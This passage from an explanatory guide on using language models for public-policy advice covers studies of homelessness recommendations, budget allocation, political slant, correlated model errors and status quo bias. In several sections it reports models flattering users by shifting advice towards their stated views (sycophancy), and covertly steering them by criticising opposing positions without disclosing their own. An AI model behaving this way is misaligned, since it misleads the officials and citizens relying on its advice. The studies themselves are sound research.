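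The overall pattern depends on these labels, which came from the process in which GPT-4.1 wrote the options. Someone else might have labelled the policing surge as a loss of bodily integrity for the people the police would move on. The capability comparison also covers only GPT-4.1, although Le Coz and colleagues write in their conclusions that models in general put immediate physical safety first. The finding gives officials good reason to check whether a model's advice on homelessness neglects what happens after people are safe, but it does not show that every model has this leaning.

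### Telling the models to consider the location

Le Coz and colleagues also tested whether reminding models of the location would bring them closer to the Johannesburg expert. They added two sentences to the instruction for the four models that are not from OpenAI. One said that the scenario was set in Johannesburg, South Africa, and the other was "Please try to take the location into account for your analysis."

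The models' first choices generally matched the expert's more often with the added sentences, even in the ten local scenarios, which already described Johannesburg in detail. The models also matched the expert more often in those scenarios than in the ten that named no place.

Adding the two sentences takes little effort and is worth trying, but the explanation is uncertain. For the local scenarios, they contained almost no new information about Johannesburg, so if they helped, they did so by making the models give more weight to facts already in the prompt. Some answers could also have changed merely because the wording was different or because models vary from one run to the next. With ten scenarios, a single changed answer moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points. A better test would include a comparison prompt with two sentences of similar length that are unrelated to the city,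 and would ask each question several times. A later section covers supplying facts that the model lacks, which is a different and usually more demanding task.

### Simulating the effects of the policies

Agreement with an expert does not show that a policy works. Le Coz and colleagues therefore also ran some of the policies through an agent-based simulation, a program in which many simulated people each follow simple rules. It works as follows:

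1. The program creates 80 simulated people. Each has a status, such as homeless or employed, and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 14 needs, which include food, shelter, friendship and self-esteem.
2. Every simulated hour, the scores fall a little.
3. Each person picks an action. Those open to a homeless person include going to a reception centre, begging and stealing food. A table of numbers sets how far each action satisfies each need. The program multiplies that number by how unmet the need is and by a weight for that type of need, then adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a person's food score is 0.2, which is 0.8 short of full. The reception centre, at 0.5 for food, contributes 0.40 before weighting, and begging, at 0.15, contributes 0.12.
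4. The action raises the score for the person's most pressing need, and the next hour begins. After 1,450 hours, or about two months, the program averages the scores of the homeless people.

The researchers simulated policies for three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had made different first choices, including the decision about the recovery money. To simulate each policy, they gave its description to another model, DeepSeek-R1, and had it edit the table. They then compared ten runs using the edited table with ten using the original.

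In that scenario, the average score for belonging (family, friendship and intimacy) was 0.821 with no policy. It rose to 0.842 with GPT-4.1's choice and fell to 0.785 with the expert's. GPT-4.1's choices also scored higher on the other groups of needs and in the other two scenarios, though sometimes only slightly. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the policies that models recommend could meet homeless people's needs better overall.

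The simulation cannot support that conclusion, mainly because DeepSeek-R1 supplied the effects of the policies. Its prompt told it to identify the needs that the policy improved most and to make at least two to four changes to the table. There was no step for identifying harm, and because changes were required, even a useless policy would have produced some effect. The simulation reported results to three decimal places, but it would have carried any mistake DeepSeek-R1 made about a policy's effects through all 1,450 hours.

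The prompt also kept most changes small, between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, homeless people can get shelter only from a reception centre, which scores 0.7, and there is no action for going home or paying rent. Homes as different as a permanent flat and a container might therefore both appear as a rise from 0.7 to 0.73. Small edits can still affect the results because each person does only one thing at a time. If an edit makes training more attractive, people may spend less time on leisure, the only source of friendship in the table. That might be why the expert's policy lowered belonging, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about friendship in Barcelona.

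Some of the differences are smaller than the simulation's random variation. The no-policy runs for the three scenarios used the same table, yet their average belonging scores ranged from 0.819 to 0.830. In one scenario, GPT-4.1's choice scored 0.842 for belonging and the expert's scored 0.839. The published significance tests compare each policy with no policy, so they do not show whether the two policies differ from each other. More runs would reduce the random variation but would not make DeepSeek-R1's edits more accurate.

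The starting scores are another reason for doubt. With no policy at all, the simulated homeless people scored about 0.96 out of 1 for safety, a group of needs that includes employment and financial security, and about 0.94 for esteem. Few people who work with the homeless would find those scores realistic. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues built the original simulation to study how laws affect wealth inequality (*Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, 2024). They set it on a simplified grid, tuned its numbers in trial runs and called it a proof of concept.

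The simulation also measures something different from the rest of the study. It groups needs by Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which people attend to food and safety before belonging and esteem. The Capability Approach sets no such order, and Aguilera, Osman and Curto argue that relying on Maslow's hierarchy oversimplifies the approach. The simulation has no separate score for practical reason, which the experts often favoured, so a policy that helped people plan their lives would get no direct credit for that.

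A simulation like this could help an office state its assumptions and see their consequences. Before using it to compare policies, analysts would have to base the policies' simulated effects on those of real programmes and check that the simulated city, without any added policy, resembles the real one.

### Using experts as the standard when they disagree

The two experts chose the same policy in only 40% of the ten scenarios that named no place, and their full rankings were almost unrelated (tau = 0.07). This makes it hard to say what a good score for a model would be. No adviser can match both experts when they disagree, so the highest possible average agreement with the two was 70%. GPT-4.1 averaged 40%, the same as the experts' agreement with each other.

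That similarity is less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-4.1 matched the Johannesburg expert in only two of the ten scenarios, so it must have differed from both experts in at least two of the four on which they agreed. In those cases, it chose a different policy from the one that two people from different continents had independently put first. Four scenarios are too few for a general conclusion, but an official should look first at these disagreements, which the average does not show.

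Le Coz and colleagues suggest that the experts disagreed because each was thinking of conditions in their own city. If so, two experts from Johannesburg should agree more about Johannesburg than an expert from Johannesburg and one from South Bend do when no city is specified. The low agreement would then mainly reflect a question that lacked necessary facts. The second expert added in the January revision makes it possible to examine this. It also allows the right comparison for a model, which is with the agreement between people who know the same place.

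Experts can also disagree because they have different values, and more local facts will not resolve those disagreements. The Johannesburg expert who preferred policing may have known something about the neighbourhood that the scenario left out, or may have given more weight than GPT-4.1 did to the people who live and trade there. A doctor who treats overdoses in the same street could know the same facts and still choose the consumption site. If that doctor had been the study's expert, GPT-4.1's answer would have counted as a match.

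A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask both the expert and the model to explain their reasoning, not proof that either is wrong. If they differ over a fact, such as whether landlords would accept the vouchers, someone can check it. If they differ over whose interests should come first, the people accountable for the policy should decide. They should not leave the decision to the model or automatically defer to an expert. The experts in this study were practitioners and scholars, whose priorities may differ from those of people who sleep on the street.

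### Repeating the comparison in another city

An office could run a better version of this test with modest resources, provided it could get enough of the experts' time:

1. Take the decisions from the office's own recent work, and have staff write the options. If a model helps, use a different one from the model under test. Allow the answer "none of these".
2. Ask at least three people who know the city to rank the options separately, before they see any model's answer. Include someone who has experienced the problem, and ask everyone for a sentence of explanation.
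3. Give every model the same prompt and the same facts as the experts, in the language the office works in. Ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time.
4. Report the agreement between experts next to the agreement between the model and each expert, with the 25% expected from guessing if there are four options.
5. Read the cases where the experts agree and the model does not, and find out which fact or value accounts for the difference.

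The number of decisions matters more than the choice of measure. If a model matches an expert on half of ten decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. With forty decisions the range narrows to about 34% to 66%, and with a hundred to about 40% to 60%. Few offices could ask experts to rank a hundred sets of policies, so most will not get a precise score. They can still learn a lot by reading twenty or thirty disagreements closely, especially if local people keep raising the same objection.

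## Choosing a model: why models give different policy advice

Two models given the same prompt can recommend different policies, as most pairs did in roughly a quarter of the homelessness scenarios. Their developers train them on different texts, reward different kinds of answer and add different standing instructions. The models also differ in how closely their advice follows the asker's opinion, which matters to officials who already favour an option.

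### Where the differences come from

A model's answers reflect opinions in the text it was trained on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three small models whose training data is public. Other models labelled a sample of the documents, classing more than nine in ten as neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to 1. On eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the positions in the documents closely matched those in the models' answers (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Most of this match was already present after the first stage of training.

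The three models' training collections were separate but contained similar positions on the eight issues. Training text may therefore explain models' shared leanings better than their differences. Models do not share every leaning. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that DeepSeek, from China, consistently supported the Chinese government on issues where the others mostly took the opposite position.

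Later training gives companies more room to differ. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the usual method, in which the model writes several answers to a question, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they ranked highly. The people ranking apply the company's rules as well as their own judgement. If the rules favour a clear recommendation, the model will tend to pick either congestion pricing or buses, whereas if they favour balance, it will tend to set out the case for each without choosing. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can teach a model to agree with its users, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

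Companies can then add standing instructions about political questions, or filters that block some requests and change some answers. They disclose only part of this, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

Timoneda tested the results in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most, the user revealed a political view in small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT took a position in more than 90% of its answers and shifted it towards the user's. Google's Gemma took none in 900 answers. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Yet all six systems moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Gemma and Claude can therefore move towards a user's opinion, and their restraint on abortion comes from how their developers trained or instructed them.

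### Own influence and ask influence

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) at Amazon separated the influence of the model's position from that of the user's. They wrote or adapted 220 questions that have no agreed answer. There were 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, everyday manners and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question had two opposing answers, such as cancelling student debt on a large scale or refusing to.

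They put the questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B in four ways, always in a new conversation:

- **Forced choice.** The model has to come down on one side. The researchers treat its pick as the model's own side.
- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest argument for a particular side.
- **Hypothetical.** The user says that someone has asked them the question, states a lean towards one side and asks for help thinking it through.
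- **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally, states a lean and asks for the same help.

A model's "own side" here means only the side it picks when forced to choose, which may not resemble a belief. The researchers varied the order of the options in this forced choice because order can affect the answer, as a later section describes.

Two other models then scored each reply from −4 to 4, without knowing which model had written it. Positive scores mean that the reply supports the model's own side. Let a be the score when the user leans towards that side, and b the score when the user leans against it. Pradhan and colleagues combine them into two measures:

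own influence: m = (a + b) / 2

ask influence: d = (a − b) / 2

Own influence (m) is how far a model's replies favour its own side, whoever is asking. Ask influence (d) is how far the replies move with the user's stated lean. On student debt, Grok's own side was against cancellation, and its replies scored 4 both for a user who opposed cancellation (a) and for one who supported it (b), so m = 4 and d = 0. If Grok had agreed fully with both users, a would have been 4 and b −4, giving m = 0 and d = 4.

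The two measures also show what each kind of user received, since a = m + d and b = m − d. The table gives these values for the 50 policy questions in the hypothetical form.

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Average for a user on the model's side | Average for an opponent | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
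| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Suppose two officials disagree about a congestion charge and each asks GPT-5.6 Terra for help. On these averages, each would get a fairly strong case for their existing view. If they asked Grok instead, the official on the side it favors would get equally strong support (2.93 against 2.94), but support for the other would average 0.11.

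Grok reached a verdict in 97% of its policy replies, so its average of 0.11 for users with opposing views probably mixes replies that argued firmly against the user with others that agreed, rather than reflecting balanced answers. On student debt and drug pricing, every reply began with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse mostly gave no verdict, so they look alike in the table. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse never stated any of those positions as its own in 282 policy replies.

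The models agreed less readily with users who were about to make the decision themselves. Ask influence fell by about half a point on average across all the subjects, while own influence stayed much the same. Own influence was weakest on public policy and more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas. Decisions such as who should get scarce housing are partly moral, so officials may see more own influence than the table suggests.

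An office is unlikely to reproduce these exact figures, because the researchers used only one English wording for each way of asking and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible. In the hypothetical and advice forms, the user always said which way they leaned, so the table doesn't show what the models would recommend to someone who didn't.

### How rarely models disclose a view

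Across all five subjects, the models stated a view as their own in 8% of hypothetical replies and 15% of advice replies. They criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 31% of hypothetical replies, and in 85% of those they did not mention having a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The evidence for steering is that the models criticised 46% of users who leaned against the model's own side, compared with 16% of those who shared it. "Covert" describes some replies better than others. An official whose proposal gets a "No" from Grok can see the disagreement, even though the reply presents it as fact instead of opinion. Roughly a quarter of the critical replies went to users who were already on the model's side, so there was no competing view to disclose. Steering is harder for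 an official to spot when a reply is presented as a fair test of an idea but finds more fault with one option than the other.

A common test of political balance, which compares how a model argues each side of an issue, would not detect any of this. All six models passed the equivalent test here. In advocacy, ask influence averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4, and own influence was close to zero. But the test only checks whether a model can argue for a side when told to, and a model can do that well while still recommending the same option to everyone who asks for advice. To find out how a model advises, an office has to ask it for advice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent.

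The researchers also examined the activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes a prompt, in the three models whose weights are public. A simple statistical test on these numbers could identify Ministral's own side on policy questions 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline guess, even though its replies mostly followed the user. When the researchers changed the activations to push against the model's own side, the advice from Qwen and Ministral reversed, but the arguments they wrote on request hardly changed. About half of Ministral's altered replies were garbled, but a weaker push garbled few of them and moved the advice in the same direction. This is good evidence that Qwen's and Ministral's own positions affect their advice. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on GPT, Grok or Claude, because their weights are not public.

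### Dividing a national social budget

Models can also disagree about spending amounts, even when nobody states a political leaning. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among 12 areas. The prompt described each country's main problems. Each model answered six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets.

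| Model | Pensions and older people, Spain | Pensions and older people, Germany | Adaptation to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% | Clear: pensions come first in Spain, health in Germany |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% | Very little |
| Grok-4 | about 11% | about 15% | Some: the share for migration rises from 3.4% to 4.8% in Germany |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% | Very little |

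The Spanish figure for Grok is derived from the four models' average. GPT-4o gave Spain's older people about $31 billion and Claude about $100 billion. According to the study's reference figures, European countries actually spend 40–45% of their social budgets on older people, so even Claude's allocation was far below the real share. The four models also gave housing in Spain an average of 8.7%, compared with about 2% in reality, and gave employment roughly twice its real share.

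Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which housing gets more attention than pensions. Their prompt could also explain the result, because it mentioned housing shortages in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. But it also mentioned ageing, and the share the models gave to pensions was still not close to the real one.

The comparison with actual spending is also slightly uneven, because the models had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the reference figures don't list. If a model had set aside 25% for such areas and divided the rest as European governments do, pensions would have received about 32%. That is still more than any model gave them, so the shortfall is real but smaller than it looks. A finance ministry could not use any of these budgets, because people already have a legal right to most of the pensions.

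Only Claude changed its priorities much between the countries. But its pension share for Germany varied from 15% to 26% between runs, so an official who asked once could have received the same figure for Germany as for Spain. DeepSeek's health share for Spain ranged from 7% to 24%.

A company's home country was a poor predictor of how its model divided the money. Claude, from the United States, and DeepSeek, from China, had the most similar spending patterns, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain. Correlation measures whether two budgets give more to the same categories and less to the same categories, so it can be almost perfect even though these two differed by nine percentage points on pensions. All four models are older than those in Pradhan and colleagues' study, and newer versions might divide the money differently.

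### Deciding what a policy is about

Two models reading the same document may pick out different parts of it. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) studied this with 91 "model policies": AI laws, bills and other documents chosen as good examples. They wrote 31 criteria in five areas: competition, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety. Six commercial models, given the same prompt, scored documents from 0 to 100 on each criterion.

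The models usually agreed on a document's main subject but not on what else it covered. For the AI section of the 2026 US defence act, all six gave national security their highest score. Their scores for safety ranged from 19 (Grok 4.1) to 55 (Gemini 3 Pro), with GPT-5.2 at 46. An official who relied on Grok's scores might not send the section to a safety specialist.

The same researchers give a similar example in a commentary, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026). Given the same checklist, ChatGPT and Claude found cybersecurity, compliance and audit provisions in a US rule on exporting advanced AI, while Grok treated the rule mainly as an export control. Grok reduced nearly two-thirds of the documents to one dominant area.

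Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models flatten complex policies. They base this on a comparison with a scoring program they built, which spread its scores more evenly. That program measures how similar a document's language is to each criterion, and most of its scores fall between 40 and 65 whatever the subject. It gave the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, 41.2 for competition and 40.7 for national security. A zero for national security would be closer to the truth. The researchers do not claim that their program is better, and there is no set of correct scores, so the useful finding is how much the commercial models differ from each other.

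The researchers then classified 883 more documents by main area. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the researchers' own program produced broadly similar totals for competition, civil rights and industrial policy, but differed over whether documents belonged under safety or national security. The published results for this larger set do not cover Grok, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The study used a single prompt, so different instructions might narrow the gaps between models.

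### Perceived political slant

Some offices will want to know whether a model leans left or right. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters did not know which model had written each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, ranked second.

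Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted and more trustworthy. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warns that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that neutrality can favour existing policy.

A model's measured slant also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default but moved well to the right when the user was a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left by default tended to move the most. A single left-right score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model, especially for local questions, such as bus routes, that don't divide people along party lines.

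### A deferential or an opinionated model

A deferential model is useful for work done after a decision has been made. If a council has adopted a congestion charge, the official drafting the public explanation needs a model that will keep to the council's reasons. But a deferential model is a poor test of a proposal, because it would probably have supported the opposite proposal too. If an official tells GPT-5.6 Terra that they favour the charge and gets a good case for it, they learn what the arguments are but very little about whether the charge is a good idea.

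An opinionated model is more likely to raise an objection, but its preferences can also push every decision an office brings to it in the same direction. A department that used Grok to review all its spending proposals might keep getting the same complaint about poorly targeted money. The complaint could be right each time, but staff would need to judge it on evidence from outside the model.

A model that makes no recommendation leaves the decision with the official, which is often what an office should want. But it can still bias the discussion through the facts and objections it selects.

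Whichever kind of model an office uses, officials can reduce the influence of the model's preferences and their own by asking for the strongest case for each option in a separate conversation. All six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study argued either side almost equally well when asked directly. The official still has to weigh the cases.

### Fixed or updated versions

A product's advice can change from one version to the next. Timoneda put the same abortion questions to Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same kind of user, but its answers still shifted towards the views of conservative users. With refusals counted as neutral, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72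 for Grok 4.3, so checking only that average would have missed the change. Grok 3 was no longer available, so Timoneda could compare the two only because the earlier answers had been saved.

An office that compares proposals over several months should use one version throughout, either one that the provider has agreed to keep or a model the office can download and run itself. Otherwise, the scores of a bid assessed in March and another assessed in June may differ only because the provider updated the model. But an office that keeps the same version for years may miss large improvements on some tasks, such as the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 on the effects of policies.

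A reasonable compromise is to update the model between projects. The office can keep twenty or thirty of its own questions, some stating a lean one way and some the other, and ask them again before each change. Staff should also record the exact model version with any advice they keep, as Carvão and colleagues recommend. The later section on rules covers what a contract should require of the provider.

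### Using several models

A unanimous answer from five models doesn't settle a question, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

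Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of models and r the average correlation between their errors, then:

effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

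Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13), and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel's majority vote on one set of questions and better on two others.

Shared training material is one likely reason that models give similar advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and notes that all large models learn from much of the same public internet. If most writing about congestion charges concerns London and Stockholm, five models may all recommend a charge for a small city with few buses because they learned from the same texts.

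Researchers disagree about how much agreement between models is too much. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 68% of them by chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such baseline depends on assumptions, such as how hard each question is. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, but the result could differ with other questions or models.

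These studies also used questions with right answers. Agreement on a policy recommendation is even weaker evidence, because the models may partly be agreeing on a ranking of values. If five models rank cutting traffic above keeping travel cheap, that isn't evidence that the city's residents would too.

A second model is more useful for the disagreements it reveals than for its vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards the right answer when too few models give it, whereas an official who reads the minority's reasons might notice it. Two or three models from different companies are probably enough for this, since the later members of Kohli's panel added very little. If they all agree,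 the official still needs an opinion from someone whose knowledge comes from other sources, such as a bus operator or a resident of the outer districts.

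## What a neutral prompt leaves the model to decide

A town official asks a model, "What is the best use of the Market Street car park?" The prompt is neutral because it does not say what the town wants from the site. Suppose the model recommends a public square because it would attract visitors and help local shops. The answer contains a goal, a busier town centre, that the official never mentioned.

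As with the question about traffic congestion, a model that simply recommends something has to choose the goal itself. It could instead ask what the town wants or explain which use would suit which aim. Different models choose different goals. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) tested models on 30 everyday tasks that specified no values and checked the answers for values such as environmentalism, diversity and community. The models differed significantly on 27 of the tasks, and versions of the same model often differed from each other.

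### Why models answer instead of asking

A human adviser who didn't know what the town wanted would probably ask. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that models seldom do. They studied research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after seeing an agent's answer. The original questions most often left out the scope (such as the period, place or population), then exact technical terms, and then preferences, such as the criteria for a good answer.

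Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from published test questions and compared three agents' reports on the full and shortened questions. When the questions lacked the scope or the technical terms, the reports met the original need much less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often. An official who leaves out the scope may therefore get a well-sourced report on a different question, and checking the sources will not reveal the problem.

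Removing preferences did less damage, often too little to be statistically significant. Preferences probably matter more in policy than this suggests. Only 150 of the shortened questions were missing a preference, compared with 477 missing their scope, so a real effect was harder to detect.

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing missing information. When they did notice, they tended to state an assumption and carry on. Those reports often lost more quality than the ones where the agent noticed nothing, perhaps because the agents noticed only the worst gaps. It is still worth an official asking for a list of assumptions, because it shows what to correct, but the list does not make the answer right. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that models in mathematics, medicine and coding also rarely detected missing information, which only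 the user could supply.

A model can word its advice cautiously and still settle a question that the evidence leaves open. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 answers about ambiguous social situations, such as whether a friend who hasn't repaid a debt has forgotten it or is avoiding the subject. In 63 of them, the model gave advice that depended on a reading the evidence didn't support, often after admitting uncertainty. Gemini did this in all 24 of its answers and Claude in 16 of 24.

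### What the model has to fill in

Most obviously, a neutral prompt leaves the model to decide what "best" means. For the car park, it could mean the most income, the most homes or the liveliest centre. On homelessness, GPT-4.1's first choices tended to put physical safety ahead of other needs. Asking for the "fairest" option narrows the choice, but the model must still decide what counts as fair. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most models were more likely than people to call a division of goods fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share, and less likely to accept divisions that met other standards of fairness. A model asked to divide repair grants fairly between districts might reject a split that residents would accept.

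The model also decides whose interests to mention. A square helps visitors and shopkeepers, but people waiting for low-rent homes may want the site for housing, and drivers who cannot walk far may need the parking. In Helming and Marsh's invented scenes, the chatbot mentions retailers and disability groups only when an official names them.

The time horizon can reverse a recommendation even when the goal stays the same. Suppose the car park earns €150,000 a year and a housing association offers €1.2 million for the site. If the town only wants money, selling is better over any period shorter than eight years and keeping the car park is better over any longer period, ignoring upkeep and interest. Advice that refers to "long-term value" without giving a number of years may seem to settle the question, but it leaves open which period applies.

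Asking models to consider the long term can also move their answers in different directions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared models' responses to policy statements in two roles: a delegate, who follows what people want now, and a trustee, who looks after their long-term interests. On raising the minimum wage, switching from delegate to trustee moved the results for Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o in opposite directions.

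Finally, the model chooses which options to discuss and which one to treat as the baseline that the others have to improve on. Researchers have studied both choices in environmental policy.

### Early evidence of cautious options

Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia asked four early chatbots (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2) about nine environmental problems, including deforestation and marine plastic. Three researchers each put 14 prompts to every chatbot about every problem, which produced 1,512 answers, according to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025). The chatbots mostly proposed modest measures, such as cleaner technology and public awareness campaigns. The newer versions were just as cautious as the older ones.

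In the University of British Columbia's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Van der Ven says the chatbots avoided radical solutions, such as dismantling colonialism and rethinking endless economic growth. Their answers often mentioned the risks to Indigenous groups but included little about the risks to women and Black people.

Whether the first omission is a fault depends partly on the reader's politics, because someone who thinks emissions can fall while the economy grows would not expect an adviser to propose ending growth. Van der Ven's complaint about awareness campaigns is stronger, because an official can check his claim that there is overwhelming evidence they don't work.

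All four chatbots in the early study are now long out of date, and later work suggests that models have no single fixed attitude to the environment. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, compared the answers of 31 models with those Germans gave in a survey. The models' answers shifted with the persona they were assigned and the ideology the user stated. The early study also could not separate a preference for mild measures from a preference for whatever is already in place, which requires asking about the same measure twice, once as a new plan and once as an existing one.

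### The Waterloo study of status quo bias

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada made this comparison in a study announced in October 2026. They tested 11 models on more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, with nearly 55,000 prompts in all. The clearest result was on policy, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). The models advised going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new.

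ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports how six models each answered 4,800 policy questions. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Another model sorted the 28,800 answers into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

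In one pair of questions, a political staffer asks whether to introduce a pause in wind turbine operation during bird migration, which would give up 1% of the turbines' emissions savings, and the chatbot recommends against it. In the other version, the pause already exists and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The chatbot then recommends keeping it.

A hypothetical chatbot that rejects a plan only when it would lose more than a set share of the emissions savings shows the size of the overall difference. To match the averages, it would accept a new pause that lost up to 34% of the savings, but would keep an existing one that lost up to 70%. The real answers were less tidy, since one chatbot refused the new pause when it would lose only 1%.

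Some coverage makes the effect sound bigger. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing. The 7.5 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a "proceed" answer divided by the chance of any other answer. The chance of a "proceed" answer roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. Those two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that compares matched questions.

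The six models behaved similarly, with differences between them accounting for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. An office is therefore unlikely to avoid this bias by changing models.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the gap. In the turbine example, answering "no" to both questions protects the existing arrangement. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports research finding that models lean towards both "no" and inaction in moral dilemmas. If many of the Waterloo questions followed the turbine pattern, a habit of saying "no" could account for part of the gap. The university also describes models saying "yes" to plans already in place, which suggests that this habit doesn't account for all of it.

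Other phrasings might also widen or narrow the gap. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested seven models in a game about sharing a common resource, giving them a suggested number that was hard to justify choosing. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers clustered on that number. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 with one wording, 0.88 with another and close to 0 with a third. GPT-5.1 scored at least 0.97 with both the first and the third.

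The models in the Waterloo study favoured existing policies even when those policies were bad for the climate. The turbine pause protects birds but raises emissions, so the chatbot chose the lower-emission option when it rejected a new pause and the higher-emission option when it defended an existing one. Wynes and colleagues worry about this bias in climate advice because current practices produce high emissions. In a city that already has a strong climate policy, the same bias might protect that policy.

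The finding should not be generalized to all advice, since the researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. The models also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada. In both countries, they recommended them less often than people already buy them, possibly because much of the models' training text describes earlier years. An official asking about any fast-changing market should check that the model's information on current practice is up to date.

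### Where the bias may come from

People have status quo bias too. Andersson, Timmons and colleagues, mostly at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, asked large, nationally representative samples to judge town layouts that favoured walking and cycling over driving. They found that the bias was a strong psychological obstacle to such changes.

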